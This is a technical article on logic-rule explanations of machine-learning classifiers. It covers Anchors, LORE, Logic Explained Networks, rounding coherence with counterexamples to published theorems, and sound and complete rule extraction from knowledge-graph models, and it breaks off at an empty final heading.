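# When logic-rule explanations contradict the classifier they explain

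## What a rule explanation claims and how it is produced

A rule explanation is a short logical statement that if an input meets certain conditions, a trained machine-learning model assigns it to a certain class. Computer scientists have extracted such statements from neural networks since the 1990s, and interest grew once automated systems began to score loan applicants and defendants. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) set out to supply the "meaningful explanations of the logic involved" that European data protection law prescribes for automated decisions. They chose rules because logic is close to the language in which people reason. But a rule is separate from the model it describes. A second program usually produces it from a sample of the model's outputs, and this process does not guarantee that the rule is true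 of the model.

### A loan classifier small enough to write down

Suppose a bank has trained a classifier on three yes/no facts about each applicant: a steady job, savings, and a past default. Its output is "grant" or "deny". These facts allow only eight kinds of applicant, so one table can show the classifier's output for every kind, along with how many of the bank's last hundred applicants were of that kind.

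| Steady job | Savings | Past default | Classifier's output | Applicants (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | grant | 34 |
| yes | no | no | grant | 20 |
| no | yes | no | grant | 10 |
| yes | yes | yes | grant | 1 |
| no | no | no | deny | 10 |
| yes | no | yes | deny | 2 |
| no | yes | yes | deny | 8 |
| no | no | yes | deny | 15 |

Nobody at the bank has this table. The staff can submit an application and read the output, but the computation in between uses more numerical weights than a person can follow. Such a trained model is an *opaque classifier*, or "black box" in much of the literature. A *post-hoc explainer* describes a finished model's decisions without changing the model. *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning*, by Lee, Wang and colleagues, instead proposes models that first produce a rule and then derive the prediction from it, partly because a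 post-hoc explanation is not guaranteed to be faithful to the model.

Rules are built from *literals*, each a condition on a single feature, such as "has savings" or "no past default". Literals joined by "and" form a *conjunction*, which can be the if-part of a rule whose then-part is a class, as in "if the applicant has a steady job and no past default, then grant". Conjunctions joined by "or" make a formula in *disjunctive normal form*, which can describe a whole class. For the loan classifier, one formula for "grant" is (job and savings) or (job and no default) or (savings and no default), which gives the right output in all eight rows.

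Most rules that explainers return are less complete. For example, the rule "if the applicant has a steady job, then grant" matches 57 of the hundred applicants, and the classifier outputs "grant" for 55 of them. The rule's *precision*, the share of matching inputs to which the classifier gives the rule's class, is therefore 55/57, or 96.5%. Its *coverage*, the share of all inputs that match, is 57%. Both figures depend on the distribution of inputs as well as the rule. If all eight kinds of applicant were equally common, precision would drop to 75%, because the classifier denies one of the four kinds that have a steady job.

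*Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which the rules and the model predict the same class. *Accuracy* compares predictions with the true labels, here whether the applicant could in fact have repaid. People easily confuse the two, but they can differ widely. Suppose the bank summarises its classifier as "grant if the applicant has a steady job, otherwise deny". This summary and the classifier disagree on twelve applicants: the ten with savings but neither a job nor a default, and the two with a job and a default but no savings. Suppose also that the summary is right about repayment for all twelve, that both are right for 82 of the others, and that both are wrong for the last six. The summary is then 94% accurate and the classifier 82% accurate, while fidelity is 88%. The summary predicts repayment well, but it misstates the classifier's decision for 12 of the 100 applicants and doesn't show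 that savings matter. Such disagreement doesn't require a contrived case, since any two yes/no classifiers that are each right on 90 inputs out of 100 can disagree on as many as 20 if their errors fall on different inputs.

How a rule should be scored depends on what it is for. Lee and colleagues score a rule against the labels in the training data. If 90% of the reviews that contain the word "awesome" at least twice are labeled "positive", the rule that predicts "positive" for such reviews has a confidence of 0.9. This suits their system, in which the rule itself produces the prediction. For a post-hoc explainer, the same score would measure how well the rule matches the labels, without taking the model's predictions into account.

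### Three readings of one rule

A reader can interpret the rule "steady job, so grant" in at least three ways, and the rule can be true under one interpretation and false under another.

On the *local reading*, the rule means that inputs that resemble the one being explained and match the rule usually get this class. A precision of 96.5% is enough to make that true, and exceptions do not refute it.

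On the *universal reading*, a rule means that every possible input matching its conjunction gets the stated class. If this is true, the conjunction is a *sufficient conjunction*. "Job and savings" is one, as the table confirms. A sufficient conjunction is also an *abductive explanation* if removing any literal would make it insufficient. "Job and savings" meets this condition, but "job and savings and no default" does not, because it would still be sufficient without "no default". "Steady job" alone is not sufficient, because the classifier denies an applicant with a job, a default and no savings. An explainer that presents it as sufficient has produced an *optimistic rule*.

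The *computational reading* concerns how the classifier computes its output. The bank's classifier might add one point for a job, one for savings and one for a clean record, and grant the loan at two points or more. No step checks for "job and savings" together, although the rule with that if-part holds for every input. Another classifier might check three conjunctions in order and stop at the first match. Both classifiers give the same outputs for all eight inputs, so querying cannot tell them apart, and a rule that is correct on the universal reading may still misdescribe the mechanism.

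People who build explainers move between these readings. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines its rules by high probability, which is the local reading, but it also calls them faithful by construction and says that the words "not bad" virtually guarantee a positive prediction. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) puts "for every" in front of its formulas, which calls for the universal reading. *PyTorch, Explain! A Python library for Logic Explained Networks* (2021) goes further and describes the formulas as representing how a network combines its inputs to arrive at a prediction. "Faithful" can thus mean true of the outputs or true of the computation. From here on, it means true of the outputs.

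### Anchors: a search for a conjunction that holds often enough

Anchors explains one prediction at a time. The user supplies a model f and an input x, and the program looks for a conjunction A, made of literals that are true of x, such that changes to the rest of the input rarely alter the prediction. It needs no access to the model's internals, only the ability to query it. Ribeiro and colleagues define precision as

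prec(A) = E over z drawn from D(z | A) of 1[f(z) = f(x)]

D is a distribution of altered copies of x, and D(z | A) is that distribution restricted to copies that match A. The term in square brackets is 1 when the model gives z the same class as x and 0 otherwise, and E takes the average. Coverage is the probability that a copy drawn from D matches A. An ideal search would return the conjunction with the largest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold τ.

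Nobody can compute the precision exactly for an arbitrary model, so the program estimates it from samples and settles for a probabilistic guarantee:

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − α

(The paper writes δ for α.) In the experiments, τ is 0.95 and α is 0.05. The confidence parameter α limits the risk that an unlucky sample makes a poor rule look good, while the threshold τ sets how many exceptions a rule may have. More sampling reduces that risk but does not remove the exceptions. With τ at 0.95, a conjunction that fails for one matching input in twenty-five still qualifies as an anchor.

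The explanation then depends on how the program alters the input. For a table of data, Ribeiro and colleagues hold the features named in A fixed and take all the other values together from a row in a validation set. For text, they replace the words outside A with random words of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar meanings. For images, they divide the picture into patches, keep the patches in A, and lay another image over the rest. They concede that the resulting pictures are quite unrealistic. The software people run handles text differently. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) point out in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* that the official version replaces each word outside A, with probability one half, by a placeholder for "unknown word".

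The loan table shows how much such a choice can matter. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) write D(z | A) as a strict conditional distribution, which counts only the copies that match the rule as drawn. If D is the bank's past applicants, that leaves only the 57 who have a job, and "steady job, so grant" clears the threshold with a precision of 96.5%. The forerunner of Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented in *Nothing Else Matters*, takes whole rows from the data except for the features that the rule constrains. Here, that means drawing any of the hundred applicants and overwriting the job column with "yes". Seventeen of the hundred have a default and no savings, and the classifier denies all seventeen even with a job written in, so precision falls to 83% and the rule fails. The rule and the model are the same in both calculations. Strict conditioning lets the search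 stop at an optimistic rule, whereas overwriting pushes it on to "job and savings" or "job and no default", which happen to be sufficient. The drawback of overwriting is that it creates combinations of features that real applicants seldom have.

The search starts from the empty conjunction, which matches everything, and adds one literal at a time. In each round, the program looks for the extension with the highest precision while trying not to waste queries. It treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines. Each candidate conjunction is a machine, and each pull is one query to the model on one altered input. The program keeps an upper and a lower bound on every candidate's precision and repeatedly samples two candidates, the current leader and the rival with the highest upper bound. The round ends when the rival's upper bound exceeds the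 leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance, 0.1 in the paper. If τ still lies between the winner's bounds, sampling continues until the rule has clearly passed or failed.

A search that keeps only one conjunction can never undo a bad early choice. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore keep the ten best in each round and return the one with the largest coverage among all the conjunctions that pass. The search always ends because the conjunction of every literal true of x is a valid anchor, though a useless one. Near a decision boundary, the search can return an anchor almost that long. One anchor in the paper, for a man the model barely classified as earning more than $50,000, uses nine of his twelve recorded features.

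The default implementation also departs from the published objective. According to Lopardo and colleagues, it minimises the length of the rule instead of maximising its coverage, because short rules tend to cover more. When a prediction is easy and several conjunctions pass, it picks one at random, so two runs on the same input can return different rules. The method is also slow. Yu and colleagues report that a single explanation can take several hours in certain settings, mostly because of sampling. Their remedy stores partial rules from earlier inputs and adapts them to new ones, which cut the samples needed to explain the language model Llama 3 (8B) by 87%. Users who pay for each query are tempted to sample less, which can make the rules less accurate.

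### LORE: a decision tree grown around one input

LORE (local rule-based explanations), by Guidotti and colleagues, resembles Anchors in that it explains one prediction and needs only queries to the classifier. Unlike Anchors, it trains a second, readable model near the input and takes the rule from that model. Both methods assume that the boundary between classes can be simple near one input even if it is complex overall.

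The program first manufactures neighbours of x with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on breeding. It starts with many copies of x. In each of ten generations it selects the fittest candidates, swaps the values of two randomly chosen features between some pairs of them, and replaces some values with random draws from the range that the feature takes in the data. To find neighbours that share the class of x, fitness is

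fitness(z) = 1[f(z) = f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − 1[z = x]

where d is a distance between 0 and 1. A candidate earns one point for getting the same class as x and up to one more for being close to it, and loses a point for being x itself. Maximising this score yields inputs that are near x, different from x, and in the same class. A second run rewards the opposite class. With the default settings the two runs together supply 1,000 neighbours, in a balanced mix of the two classes and crowded around the boundary.

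The method then trains a decision tree on these neighbours, using the model's outputs as labels. A decision tree is a flowchart of conditions in which each input follows exactly one path from the top (the root) to an end point (a leaf) that gives its class. The conditions on the path that x follows become the if-part of the rule, and the class at the leaf becomes the then-part. Guidotti and colleagues illustrate this with a loan applicant who is 22, works as a clerk and has an income of 800. Her path gives the rule: if age is at most 25, the job is clerk and income is at most 900, then deny.

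LORE also returns counterfactual rules, which describe what would have to change for the applicant to get the opposite decision. It collects all paths that end in the opposite class and keeps those with the fewest conditions that x violates. In the example, two paths tie with one violated condition each, one requiring an income above 900 and the other a different kind of job.

The rule is true of the tree by construction, but whether it is true of the model depends on how well the tree imitates the model. The manufactured applicants limit how exactly the tree can place its cut at an income of 900. The then-part also comes from the tree, so the rule can name a different class from the one the model gave to the input being explained. Guidotti and colleagues therefore report several scores for agreement between tree and model. "Fidelity" measures it on the manufactured neighbours from which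 the tree learned, "l-fidelity" only on the neighbours that match the rule, and "hit" on the single input x. Averaged over their datasets and models, the hit rate was 96.2%. For inputs altered as a counterfactual rule prescribes, tree and model agreed in only 58.8% of cases, which is poor for a rule that an applicant may act on.

The hit rate is the only score measured on real people, and it tests each tree only on the person whose decision the tree was grown to explain. The other scores are measured on generated neighbours, half of which are in each class by design, whatever the split among real applicants.

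### Logic Explained Networks: a formula for a whole class

Anchors and LORE describe how a classifier behaves near one input. A Logic Explained Network can do that too, but it usually produces a formula for an entire class. It is a neural network whose inputs must all be quantities a person can name, each scaled between 0 and 1. Yes/no features can be used as they are. For others, such as income, Ciravegna and colleagues suggest dividing the range into bins or comparing the value with a reference level.

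The network can be used as a classifier or as a post-hoc explainer. As a classifier, it learns from the true labels, replaces the opaque model, and explains its own predictions with formulas. As a post-hoc explainer, it runs beside an opaque classifier and learns to reproduce that classifier's outputs. Its training penalty grows with the gap between its outputs and the classifier's on the available data, and does not depend on the true labels. Ciravegna and colleagues recommend the classifier role where transparency matters most and some loss of accuracy is tolerable, and the explainer role where performance matters most and approximate explanations are acceptable.

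During training, a further penalty pushes the less useful weights towards zero, and pruning then removes connections or whole inputs. In one variant, the program computes the overall size of the weights leading out of each input, divides it by the largest such value, and deletes every input that scores below 0.5. Pruning is meant to keep the rules short, since each remaining input can add a literal to every conjunction. If the opaque classifier uses a deleted input, the network can no longer fully reproduce the classifier's behaviour.

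To extract a rule, the program passes the data through the trained network and rounds inputs and outputs at 0.5, so that a value of at least 0.5 counts as "yes" and a smaller one as "no". This gives a truth table with one row per example. The program turns each example that the network puts in the class into a conjunction with one literal per surviving input, which is the feature's name if the value rounded to yes and its negation if it rounded to no. It then discards duplicates and joins the remaining conjunctions by "or".

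Ciravegna and colleagues demonstrate this on "exclusive or", the function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The input (0.2, 0.7) rounds to (no, yes) and gives "(not A) and B". The input (0.6, 0.3) rounds to (yes, no) and gives "A and (not B)". Joining the two conjunctions with "or" gives the correct formula.

On the loan table, with a network that has learned all eight outputs and kept all three inputs, the procedure finds only four different conjunctions among the 65 granted applicants. Three of them cover 34, 20 and 10 applicants, and the fourth, "job and savings and past default", covers one. Ciravegna and colleagues advise building the class formula from the most frequent conjunctions, so that outliers do not clutter it. Without the fourth conjunction, the formula for "grant" simplifies to "no past default, and either a steady job or savings", which agrees with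 the classifier on 99 of the 100 applicants.

In the last step, the program can turn this summary into a general law by adding "for every input" and "if and only if": for every applicant, the output is "grant" if and only if there is no past default and there is a job or savings. Ciravegna and colleagues explicitly assume that a relation found in the sampled data also holds for inputs outside it. In the loan example, the law is false even within the sample, because one person with a past default got the loan. A rule can therefore have a correctly calculated fidelity of 99% and still be false as a universal statement.

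As a post-hoc explainer, the method can lose fidelity in two places: between the opaque classifier and the network that imitates it, and between that network and the formula. Using the network itself as the classifier removes only the first gap. Ciravegna and colleagues expected explanations in this role to match the predictions perfectly. Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues disagree in *Categorical Explaining Functors*, reporting limited fidelity because rounding can turn two inputs with opposite classes into the same conjunction. Their objection carries some weight because Francesco Giannini and Pietro Barbiero, who co-wrote the paper, also helped invent Logic Explained Networks.

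### Rules that contradict each other and rules that are untrue

A finished set of rules can go wrong in two ways. Two rules with different classes may both match the same input, which is called a *negative overlap*. Or the if-part of a rule may not guarantee the class that the rule names.

The loan classifier supplies an example of a negative overlap. "Steady job, so grant" has a precision of 96.5% among the past applicants. "Past default, so deny" matches 26 of them, 25 of whom the classifier denies, which makes 96.2%. Both rules clear a threshold of 0.95. Yet three applicants have both a job and a default, and for them the rules give opposite answers. On the local reading nothing is amiss, as both rules usually hold. On the universal reading at least one of them must be false, because the classifier outputs only one class for each input. (Here both are: the classifier grants one of the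 three loans and denies the other two.)

Ribeiro and colleagues foresaw such clashes but thought them unlikely, because anchors have high precision and the program favours sets with little overlap when it selects anchors to show the user. If a clash did occur, they would alert the user and perhaps raise the precision threshold. For two given rules, the argument from precision is sound if both precisions refer to the same distribution. Every input covered by two opposing rules is an exception to at least one of them, and exceptions make up at most 5% of what each rule covers. For rules that cover 57 and 26 applicants in a hundred, that allows two exceptions to the first and one to the second, so the overlap can contain at most 3 people, which is the number it does contain. The argument is weaker in practice because each anchor's precision is measured on altered copies of its own input, so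 two anchors rarely share a distribution. More rules also create more chances for a clash. A set of a hundred anchors, fifty for each class, contains 2,500 opposing pairs. Even two of the paper's own examples, from a lending website, conflict. One predicts a bad loan for credit scores up to 649, and the other predicts a good loan for scores from 649 to 699 with loans between $5,400 and $10,000. An applicant with a score of exactly 649 who wants $6,000 matches both, most likely because of how the bin edges were printed.

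In LORE, rules from the same tree cannot contradict each other because the tree's paths never overlap. But LORE builds a new tree for each input it explains, so nothing ensures that the rules for two applicants are consistent.

A set of rules can also be free of contradictions and still be wrong about the model. "Steady job, so grant" and "no job and no savings, so deny" never apply to the same applicant, but the job rule still doesn't hold for every input. Contradictions are easier to find than false rules. Anyone can spot the clash between "steady job, so grant" and "past default, so deny" by reading the two rules, without running the classifier. To discover that "steady job, so grant" is false by itself, someone has to run the classifier on an applicant with a job, a default and no savings, and only two of the last hundred applicants fit that description.

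## Proofs about turning continuous models into yes/no rules

The loan classifier takes only yes/no facts, but most classifiers take numbers, such as an income or a score between 0 and 1. A Logic Explained Network rounds these numbers before it writes a rule. This rounding alone can make the rule false, even if the network imitates the classifier perfectly and the data include every kind of input. A function with two inputs is enough to prove this.

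### Opposite classes under one rule

Fioravanti and colleagues take the function

f(x, y) = min(1, x + y)

which adds two numbers between 0 and 1 and caps the sum at 1. Fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, uses this capped sum as one version of "or", the Łukasiewicz disjunction. The rounding threshold is again 0.5, for the inputs and the output alike.

Suppose x rates an applicant's job security, y rates her savings, and a bank grants the loan if the capped sum of x and y is at least 0.5. An applicant at (0.2, 0.2) gets 0.4 and is denied, while another at (0.2, 0.4) gets 0.6 and receives the loan. After rounding, both count as having neither a secure job nor savings, so an explainer that works on rounded inputs gives both decisions the same if-part, "not x and not y". This is a negative overlap in which the two rules match exactly the same inputs. On the universal reading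 both rules are false, because each applicant is a counterexample to the other's rule. More data would not help, since the explainer discards the difference between 0.2 and 0.4 before searching for a rule.

### δ-coherence

Write δ for the rounding step, applied to each number in a list separately. Fioravanti and colleagues call a function f *δ-coherent* at an input x if

δ(f(x)) = δ(f(δ(x)))

The left side is the ordinary yes/no output. The right side is the result of rounding the inputs, running the function on those zeros and ones, and rounding again. The function is δ-coherent if the two sides agree at every input. Its class then depends only on the rounded inputs, so a truth table with one row per combination of yes and no describes it without error, and a formula taken from that table is true on the universal reading. If the inputs are already yes/no, as in the loan table, the condition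 always holds because rounding doesn't change them.

The function min(x, y), another fuzzy version of "and", is δ-coherent. The smaller of two numbers is at least 0.5 exactly when both are, so rounding before or after taking the minimum gives the same result. The Łukasiewicz conjunction, max(0, x + y − 1), is not δ-coherent. At (0.6, 0.6) it gives 0.2, which rounds to "no", but rounding the inputs first gives (1, 1), where the function equals 1, or "yes". The Łukasiewicz functions add their inputs, so the result can cross the threshold even when no input does.

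The capped sum is incoherent on 1/8 of the unit square. Rounding divides the square into four cells with sides of 1/2. In three of them, at least one input is 0.5 or more, so the output is "yes" throughout and no point is incoherent. In the fourth, both inputs are below 0.5, and the line x + y = 0.5 runs diagonally across the cell. Points below the line are classified "no", as (0, 0) is. Points on or above it are classified "yes", so they are incoherent, and they form a triangle of area ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8. The Łukasiewicz conjunction has the mirror image of this triangle in the cell where both inputs are at least 0.5, so its incoherent area is also 1/8.

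That figure limits the fidelity any explainer can achieve with rounded inputs. A formula must give the whole mixed cell one class, but half of the cell belongs to each class, so the formula is wrong on at least an eighth of the square. If inputs are spread evenly, fidelity cannot exceed 87.5%. This limit depends on the distribution. If nearly all inputs lie close to 0 or 1, the loss is negligible, but if they all fall in the mixed cell and split evenly across the diagonal, no formula can exceed 50% fidelity.

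Choosing better thresholds sometimes removes the problem. Fioravanti and colleagues also consider a classifier that answers "yes" if the first input is below 0.4 and the second is above 0.6. Rounding at 0.5 yields "not x₁ and x₂", which is wrong on 9% of the square, for instance at (0.4, 0.55). Cutting the first input at 0.4 and the second at 0.6 would give an exact rule. No pair of cuts does this for the capped sum, because its boundary is diagonal. Finer bins reduce the error but don't eliminate it. With ten bins per feature, approximating the addition takes five conjunctions, "y ≥ 0.4, or x ≥ 0.1 and y ≥ 0.3, or x ≥ 0.2 and y ≥ 0.2, or x ≥ 0.3 and y ≥ 0.1, or x ≥ 0.4", and the formula is still wrong on 2.5% of the square.

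Coherence is a strict requirement for a neural network. A neuron that compares a weighted sum of two inputs with a cut-off separates the classes along a straight line. Unless that line misses the inside of the square or coincides with x = 0.5 or y = 0.5, it passes through some cell and leaves both classes in it. Later layers can correct this, so a network may be coherent even though some of its parts are not.

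### Rules for layers that misdescribe the network

A deep network passes numbers through several layers. It is tempting to explain each layer separately and then substitute one set of rules into the next. Fioravanti and colleagues show how this goes wrong with two layers that each take a single number:

- f(x) = 0.2 if x is below 0.5, and 1 otherwise
- g(0) = 0, and g(x) = 1 for every x above 0

The network applies f and then g. Feeding 0 and 1 to f and rounding the outputs gives a rule for f. The outputs are 0.2 and 1, which round to "no" and "yes", so the rule is "yes exactly if the input is yes". For the same inputs, g outputs 0 and 1, so it gets the same rule. Substituting f's rule into g's gives "the network answers yes exactly if x is yes".

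In fact the network answers "yes" to everything. When x is below 0.5, f outputs 0.2, not 0, and g maps 0.2 to 1. The combined rule is therefore wrong for every x below 0.5, half of the range. An explainer applied to the whole network would have found the correct rule, "always yes", because a constant function is δ-coherent. The error comes from g, which gives different outputs for 0.2 and 0.

A program that derived g's rule from the values f actually outputs, 0.2 and 1, would get "yes" for both and avoid this mistake. It would still go wrong if f output 0 for some inputs and 0.2 for others, because both round to "no" but g treats them differently.

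The layer g also shows that the incoherent share of a function can exceed the error that a rule must make. g is incoherent at every point strictly between 0 and 0.5, which is half of its range, yet the rule "always yes" is wrong about g only at 0. The two can differ because incoherence counts disagreements with one particular rule, the one read off at pure zeros and ones. For the capped sum, the incoherent share happens to equal the smallest possible error.

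### What the explaining functor preserves

If both layers are δ-coherent, the substitution is safe. The rounded output of g then depends only on its rounded input, which is the rounded output of f, which in turn depends only on the rounded x. In symbols,

δ(g(f(x))) = δ(g(δ(f(x)))) = δ(g(δ(f(δ(x))))) = δ(g(f(δ(x))))

so the two layers together are coherent as well, and by repeating the step one can chain any number of them.

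Fioravanti and colleagues express this in category theory. A *category* consists of objects and arrows between them, where an arrow ending at an object can be chained with any arrow starting there. In one category here, the arrows are δ-coherent functions between lists of numbers from 0 to 1. In another, they are truth tables, which turn lists of yes/no values into lists of yes/no values. A *functor* translates one category into another so that chains remain chains and an arrow that changes nothing becomes one that changes nothing.

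The *explaining functor* translates each coherent function into a truth table by feeding it only zeros and ones and rounding its outputs. Translating a whole chain of layers gives the same table as translating each layer separately and chaining the tables, so a reader can substitute the rule for one layer into the rule for the next and trust the result. Fioravanti and colleagues describe the functor as preserving logical entailment, but their theorem establishes this more specific property about chaining, and only for functions that are already coherent.

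### Two repairs and a mistaken remark

For the many functions that are not coherent, Fioravanti and colleagues propose a coherent replacement that keeps the original output wherever the original is coherent. One construction replaces the output at each incoherent point with the value of another function, which must itself be coherent. The other adds an input c to the function and returns the value of c at incoherent points. According to two theorems in the published paper, both constructions always produce a coherent function, but the capped sum is a counterexample to both theorems.

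The error goes back to a remark that follows the definition of δ-coherence. In *Logic Explanation of AI Classifiers by Categorical Explaining Functors*, the preprint of the same work, Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues (2025) say that a function coherent at one point is coherent at every point with the same rounding, and the published version repeats this. But the capped sum is coherent at (0.2, 0.2), where both sides of the definition give "no", and incoherent at (0.2, 0.4), although both points round to (0, 0). The remark would also imply that every function is coherent and that none needs repair. Rounding does not change a point made up of zeros and ones, so every function is coherent at such a point. Each cell, meaning the set of points with the same rounding, contains one of these points, so the remark would make every function coherent throughout the cell.

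The proofs of both theorems appear to rely on this remark, because they treat a point and its rounded version as if the same case of the construction applied to both. Different cases can apply, as they do when the capped sum is corrected with the constant 1 as the substitute. The capped sum is incoherent at (0.2, 0.4), so the corrected output there is 1, or "yes". It is coherent at the rounded point, (0, 0), so it keeps its output of 0, or "no". The corrected function therefore still gives different answers before and after rounding. The correction changes no classes, since every incoherent point of the capped sum already had the class "yes".

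| Version of the capped sum | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.4) | Coherent? | Share of the square whose class changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | no | yes | no | none |
| Output 1 at incoherent points only | no | no | yes | no | none |
| Output 1 throughout the mixed cell | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1/8 |
| Output computed from the rounded input | no | no | no | yes | 1/8 |

Replacing the output throughout any cell that contains an incoherent point closes the gap, as the third row shows. Every point of such a cell, including the corner, then takes its value from the substitute, which is coherent by assumption. But this also overrides the original at points where it was coherent. With the constant 1 as the substitute, the repaired classifier grants the loan to an applicant at (0, 0), and the rule becomes "always yes". The point-by-point repair also works if the substitute agrees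 with the original at the corner of each affected cell. The original applied to the rounded input always meets this condition. With that substitute, the repaired classifier refuses the applicant at (0.2, 0.4). Both working repairs misstate the original's class on an eighth of the square, the minimum for any rule over these two rounded inputs.

Fioravanti and colleagues note that *PyTorch, Explain!* had already used the constant 1 and that the explanations gained fidelity and accuracy. The counterexample does not cast doubt on that gain, but it means the theorem cannot explain it.

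The additional input fails in the same way. With c set to 1, the extended function returns c at (0.2, 0.4), so the answer is "yes". Rounding changes the input to (0, 0) and leaves c at 1, but there the function ignores c and returns 0. A coherent extension can keep the original output at all coherent points, but only if the new input is useless. The corners are coherent, so c doesn't affect the output there, and coherence requires the rest of each cell to give the same yes/no answer as its corner.

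The repair helps if c decides the class throughout the mixed cell. If c is 1 exactly when the capped sum is at least 0.5, the rule "x or y or c" is right for every input. But finding the value of c requires running the classifier on the unrounded numbers. In their experiments, Fioravanti and colleagues add a flag of this kind, which marks the incoherent inputs. A reader who sees the flag in a rule learns that the classifier departs from the simple rule for this applicant, but not what about her job or savings made the difference.

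### Why no repair works layer by layer

Fioravanti and colleagues prove that, for every repair that produces coherent functions and leaves already coherent ones unchanged, repairing the layers and then chaining them can give a different result from chaining the layers and then repairing the whole.

The layer g from above shows why. It answers "no" at 0 and "yes" at 0.2, and a coherent replacement must give both inputs the same class. Suppose the replacement answers "no". Place in front of it a layer that outputs 0.2 whatever it receives. The original network then always answers "yes". It is constant, hence coherent, and a repair of the whole leaves it as it is. Repairing the layers separately leaves the constant layer alone but swaps g for its replacement, and the result is "no". If the replacement answers "yes" instead, a layer that always outputs 0 produces the opposite mismatch. The same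 reasoning applies to any incoherent function of one input, since its replacement must differ from it somewhere and a constant layer can aim at exactly that point. (The proof in print selects its points in a way that again depends on the mistaken remark, but the conclusion does not need it.)

Fioravanti and colleagues avoid the obstacle by redefining chaining. They treat functions with the same repaired version as equivalent, and they chain two functions by chaining their repaired versions. With this definition, the explanations always fit together. However, the explanations describe the repaired layers, which may behave differently from the network in use. If we repair g from the earlier example by rounding its input, the chained explanation of f and g is again "yes exactly if x is yes", but the original network still answers "yes" to everything.

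### Rules read from learned weights

Sums also cause problems for models that never round their inputs. A *knowledge graph* is a database of facts such as contact(alice, bob) or diagnose(bob, flu), and researchers train models to predict its missing facts. Some of these models come with a procedure that reads rules directly from the learned weights. The rules are in Datalog, a language of if-then statements with variables, such as "if x had contact with z, and z has disease y, then x has disease y".

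*Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) calls a set of rules *sound* for a model if, on every possible dataset, the model predicts every fact that the rules derive. The set is *complete* if the rules derive every fact that the model predicts. The paper reserves "faithful" for rules that are both, a stricter use of the word than "true of the outputs". Soundness is the universal reading applied to databases, and an unsound rule is an optimistic one. Rules in this setting can be false, but they can never contradict each other, because every rule concludes that some fact holds and none concludes that a fact does not.

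*Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Alice has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and she has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. The model predicts flu for Alice. The rule "if x has a symptom that indicates disease y, then x has y" derives this prediction, but it also derives tuberculosis, which the model does not predict, so the rule is unsound. A rule that requires both the symptom and contact with a patient who has the disease derives only flu.

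Tena Cucala and colleagues analysed Neural-LP, an influential model that learns weighted rules. In simplified form, it gives each candidate fact the score

score = sum over rules r of (weight of r) × (number of ways the if-part of r matches the data)

and predicts the fact if the score exceeds a threshold β. The extraction procedure returns each rule whose weight exceeds a second threshold, γ. If no weight is negative and γ is at least β, the extracted rules are sound: a single match already lifts the score above β, and nothing else in the data can pull it down again. If γ is lower, they can be unsound. With β at 0.5 and a rule of weight 0.5, one match gives a score of 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold, so the model predicts nothing. Any γ below 0.5 lets the rule through, and the rule then derives a fact that the model rejects.

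Completeness is harder to get because the score counts how many times a rule matches, while the result of a Datalog rule depends only on whether its if-part matches at all. Wang and colleagues, who proved similar results for DRUM, a successor to Neural-LP, give an example. A rule predicts that x has disease y if x had contact with someone who has it. Each such contact adds 1 to the score, and the threshold β is 1.5, so a diagnosis requires at least two sick contacts.

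The proof that no set of Datalog rules can reproduce such a model uses a renaming. Suppose Alice has two sick contacts, Bob and Carol, and the rules correctly derive that she has flu. If we replace "Carol" with "Bob" everywhere in the data, the rules still derive flu as long as they do not mention Carol by name, because every if-part that matched before still matches. But Alice now has only one sick contact, so the model no longer predicts flu. Rules that derive everything the model predicts therefore also derive something it does not. For the same reason, yes/no rules cannot reproduce the capped sum, in which two pieces of evidence that are too weak separately can be strong enough together.

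Both groups measured how incomplete the sound rules are in practice. Tena Cucala and colleagues trained Neural-LP on twelve benchmark datasets drawn from three knowledge graphs and set γ equal to β, which yields the largest set of rules that the theorem guarantees to be sound. On the datasets from two of the graphs, FB15K-237 and NELL-995, the rules often derived less than 3% of the facts that the model predicted. On those from WN18RR, which links English words, they typically derived between 5% and 30%. Wang and colleagues found less than 7% for DRUM on the same benchmarks. The rules are all sound, but they leave the remaining predictions unexplained. This is partly because, in the Neural-LP models, the weight of each full-length rule is a product of seven numbers that are mostly below 0.5. Since 0.5⁷ is about 0.008, few rules pass a threshold of 0.01 or more.

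One remedy is to let rules count, which Wang and colleagues do by extending Datalog with inequalities. A rule can then require contact with two different people, z₁ and z₂, who both have the disease. Every DRUM model has a sound and complete set of rules in this extended language, and an algorithm can extract it. However, the algorithm must go through all combinations of match counts for all candidate if-parts. With nine relations, each usable in both directions, and at most two conditions per if-part, there are 342 candidates and at least 2³⁴² combinations. A faster algorithm extracts sound rules that cover all predictions on one fixed dataset. It finished in under three minutes on the benchmarks, but its rules may fail to explain new predictions once the data change.

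The other remedy is to stop the model from counting. Tena Cucala and colleagues replace the sums in Neural-LP with maxima, so that only the strongest match determines the score. The extracted rules are then sound and complete when γ equals β, and the modified model performed about as well as the original. The corresponding change to DRUM reduced accuracy more in some cases, from 87.0% to 59.5% on one of the NELL-995 datasets and from 63.8% to 39.5% on one from WN18RR. On most of the FB15K-237 datasets the difference was small, and on a dataset of family relations the restricted model did slightly better, at 93.1% against 90.2%. The loss of accuracy thus depends on whether the task requires counting.

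### Negative weights and averages

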